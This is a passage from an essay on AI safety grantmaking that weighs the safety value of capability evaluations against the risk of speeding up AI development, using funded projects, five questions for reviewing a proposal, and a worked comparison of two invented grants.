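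*SWE-smith* (2025), the project that has a language model plant bugs in working software, is a clearer case of safety money going to training material. It produced 50,000 tasks for training coding agents, and the team used them to train an open model that solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The team thanked Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding but did not name the grant, so Open Philanthropy's money may not have come from the 2023 call.

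SWE-smith probably didn't speed up open developers much. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared it with SWE-Gym, a smaller set that appeared a few months earlier, and got slightly worse results from SWE-smith. The paper's own data, drawn from real projects, raised another open model's score from 22% to 64%. Open developers therefore had a comparable data set before SWE-smith and a better one within a year of it. Still, Cotra's survey had asked respondents to judge a plan to measure agents, not a 50,000-task training set.

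### The second call

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for work on improving capability evaluations, offering $200,000 to $5 million per project. It thought the evaluations that governments and companies relied on were not good enough, for three reasons. Existing tests of dangerous abilities were too easy, and a high score on one did not prove that a model was dangerous. Researchers could not predict how much a model would gain from better prompts, tools or further training. Outside evaluators already struggled to get access to models, and tighter security would make access harder to get.

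It offered money for work on each problem. New benchmarks had to measure an agent's ability to do something that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, attacking computer networks or evading human oversight. Open Philanthropy said it preferred tests of hacking to tests of general programming, and that it most wanted tests of the hardest steps in hacking. Uesato had drawn the same distinction in 2023, and it is an improvement on a call that had paid for tests of office work. The overlap remains, however, because the list also includes AI research, where developers have the strongest reason to want better models.

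The part of the call on the science of evaluation also overlapped with capabilities research. It asked for work on how much performance improves with each further investment in prompting, tools and fine-tuning. An evaluator needs to know this to set a safety margin, and a developer could use it to plan a budget. A reader suggested studying an old model instead, by adding the improvements discovered since its release and measuring how much its scores rose. A member of the funder's staff liked that idea, but thought work on the newest models would also show what the upper limit might be. The staff member would have been surprised if outsiders doing such work sped up capabilities much, and could imagine keeping the methods private. Studying an old model seems the better choice, since developers have mostly adopted those improvements already.

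*Evals projects I'd like to see*, which advertised a call for proposals on Open Philanthropy's behalf a week before the deadline, reported that many strong proposals for benchmarks had come in. It described more easy opportunities in the science of evaluation and, above all, in outside access and security than in benchmarks. Researchers like building benchmarks, which other researchers cite and use, so a funder that waits for applications will tend to get benchmarks.

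The grants that followed partly corrected this. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records that $3.4 million from the call went to a test covering every stage of a cyberattack. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $10.9 million in the same month for OpenMined, a nonprofit working on secure enclaves for evaluating language models. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. An evaluator could put secret tasks into one, a company could put in a secret model, and only the score would come out. In principle, Epoch could then test a company's model on FrontierMath without showing that company the problems.

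Open Philanthropy also gave $615,000 to the University of Illinois for work on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that would let a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the weights. *C* is close to zero because neither technique makes a model more capable. *S* is uncertain because both still have to work for very large models at an acceptable cost.

### Other funders

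The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, announces grants from a separate AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several projects on biological and cyber risks, chosen from over 100 proposals. One, at Morgan State University, compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. A regulator can learn from this kind of study how much a model helps a person, but a developer gets little to train on.

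The UK's AI Security Institute distributes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and Open Philanthropy encouraged its applicants to use it. The institute has also asked outsiders to supply evaluations and agent scaffolding, the tools and prompts built around a model. Better scaffolding also makes agents more capable, as does other work on elicitation.

Funders without a particular focus on safety have less reason to separate assessing models from improving them. The US National Science Foundation, for example, gave $300,000 for a project titled *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models*.

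### Five questions for a proposal

Funders can use the evidence from these grants to judge new ones. The order of the questions below matters, because a bad answer to the first leaves little reason to ask the others.

1. **Who will act on the result?** The applicant should name an office or a team, the decision it faces, roughly when, and what result would change it. The funder can then ring that office and ask. "Policymakers" is not an answer. Soares's objection was that nobody had a plan for reacting, and this is how a funder finds out whether he is right about a particular test.

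2. **Would developers build it anyway?** Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* seeks tests of whether a model can carry out a research project from start to finish, and Meta's *Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation Research Grant* invites university staff to propose new benchmarks. A yes reduces *C* more than *S*, provided the grantee publishes the results, because the company's own test might have stayed private.

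3. **Can the output serve as a reward?** The outputs to worry about most are graders and published methods for making tasks. The funder should ask about by-products as well, including training data and the agent used for the first measurements. Habryka's condition belongs here too, since a big training run can hide in the budget of a measurement project.

4. **Who gets access, and when?** FrontierMath shows why the contract has to settle this before anyone writes a task. A grantee could give regulators the tasks first, publish scores with each new model, and release the tasks only when the best models pass nearly all of them. By then outsiders can check the old scores, and leading developers have little left to learn from the tasks.

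5. **What else could the money do?** The comparison should be with a specific project the funder would otherwise support, not with leaving the money in the bank, unless that is what would really happen.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, says Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money in AI grants that year, and that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars wait another year. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, had earlier told a critic of the funder's record that staff time was limiting the team. He added that he and his colleagues were somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready projects they had found.

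One unconvinced reader of the recruitment post thought he could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each make good use of another $10 million. The reply was that a group might be able to use more money well but fall short of the funder's standard or still be waiting for review. The objection and the reply can both be true, in which case *A* depends as much on which queue a proposal is in as on how good the alternatives are.

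### Two invented grants

Suppose a funder has to choose between two proposals for $2 million each. The first would create 150 AI research tasks, each of which would take an expert several days, and publish them online with automatic graders. It resembles *ML Research Benchmark* (2024), a set of AI research tasks that Open Philanthropy paid for. The second would audit the tests behind companies' published safety claims about 20 recent models. The auditors would check whether the graders worked, whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the models' abilities, and whether the scores measured safety.

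The figures below are made up and measured in arbitrary points of risk. *S* is the chance that the work changes a decision, multiplied by the value of that change. *C* is how many months sooner developers get something useful, multiplied by the harm of each month.

| | Task suite | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing a decision | 10% | 15% |
| Value if it does | 200 | 100 |
| *S* | 20 | 15 |
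| Months sooner for developers | 4 | 2 |
| Harm per month | 2 | 0.5 |
| *C* | 8 | 1 |
| *S* − *C* | 12 | 14 |

The suite gets the higher value because it could warn people that AI was about to take over AI research, which matters more than one company's faulty claim. The audit gets the higher chance because it deals with claims companies have already made to regulators and the public. The audit's *C* is not zero, since an engineer can use a list of broken tests. If the best other use of the money is worth 10, both grants are worth making and the audit is slightly better. If that other use is worth 13, only the audit is worth funding, and if it is worth 15, neither grant is.

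A lead of two points is easy to overturn.

| Change to the assumptions | Task suite | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 |
| Developers would have built an equal suite a month later | 18 | 14 |
| The grantee keeps the tasks private, which cuts *C* to a quarter | 18 | 14 |
| The same, but people trust secret tests less and the suite's chance falls to 5% | 8 | 14 |
| The grantee also publishes its method for making tasks, and the harm rises to 5 a month | 0 | 14 |
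| A regulator agrees in advance to use the audit, and its chance rises to 30% | 12 | 29 |
| Nobody has to respond to the audit, and its chance falls to 5% | 12 | 4 |

Christiano guesses that sharing information does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm. That ratio would also reverse the ranking, by putting the suite between 16 and 18.

Small errors in the chance of changing a decision matter just as much. The suite overtakes the audit if the suite's chance is above 11% instead of 10%, or if the audit's is below 13% instead of 15%. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a percentage point or two, so the funder would do better to try to raise them than to argue about them. For example, it could get the EU's AI Office to say beforehand how it would use an audit. The AI Office can already demand documents from developers, which makes it a more promising reader than most.

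Some of the assumptions are also linked. By late 2026 the leading developers had plenty of private measures of AI research, so an open suite would give them a head start of perhaps a month. The shorter head start alone favours the suite, but the world would also learn less from the suite for the same reason, given that METR had already reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. If the suite's chance of changing a decision also falls to 5%, it is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points, which is less than the audit. That seems the more realistic version, though an open suite would still give developers outside the leading group a head start of more than a month.

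A funder short of staff also needs to compare projects by the good they do per hour of staff time. Suppose the suite arrives as a finished application and takes 40 hours to review, while the audit takes 80 because someone must find a founder and help set up a new organisation. On the original figures, the suite yields 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3 points per hour and the audit 14 ÷ 80 = 0.175, so the suite ranks first for this funder, although the audit does more good per dollar. The audit would rank first only if the funder could arrange it in under about 47 hours, which is more likely if an existing evaluator takes it on.
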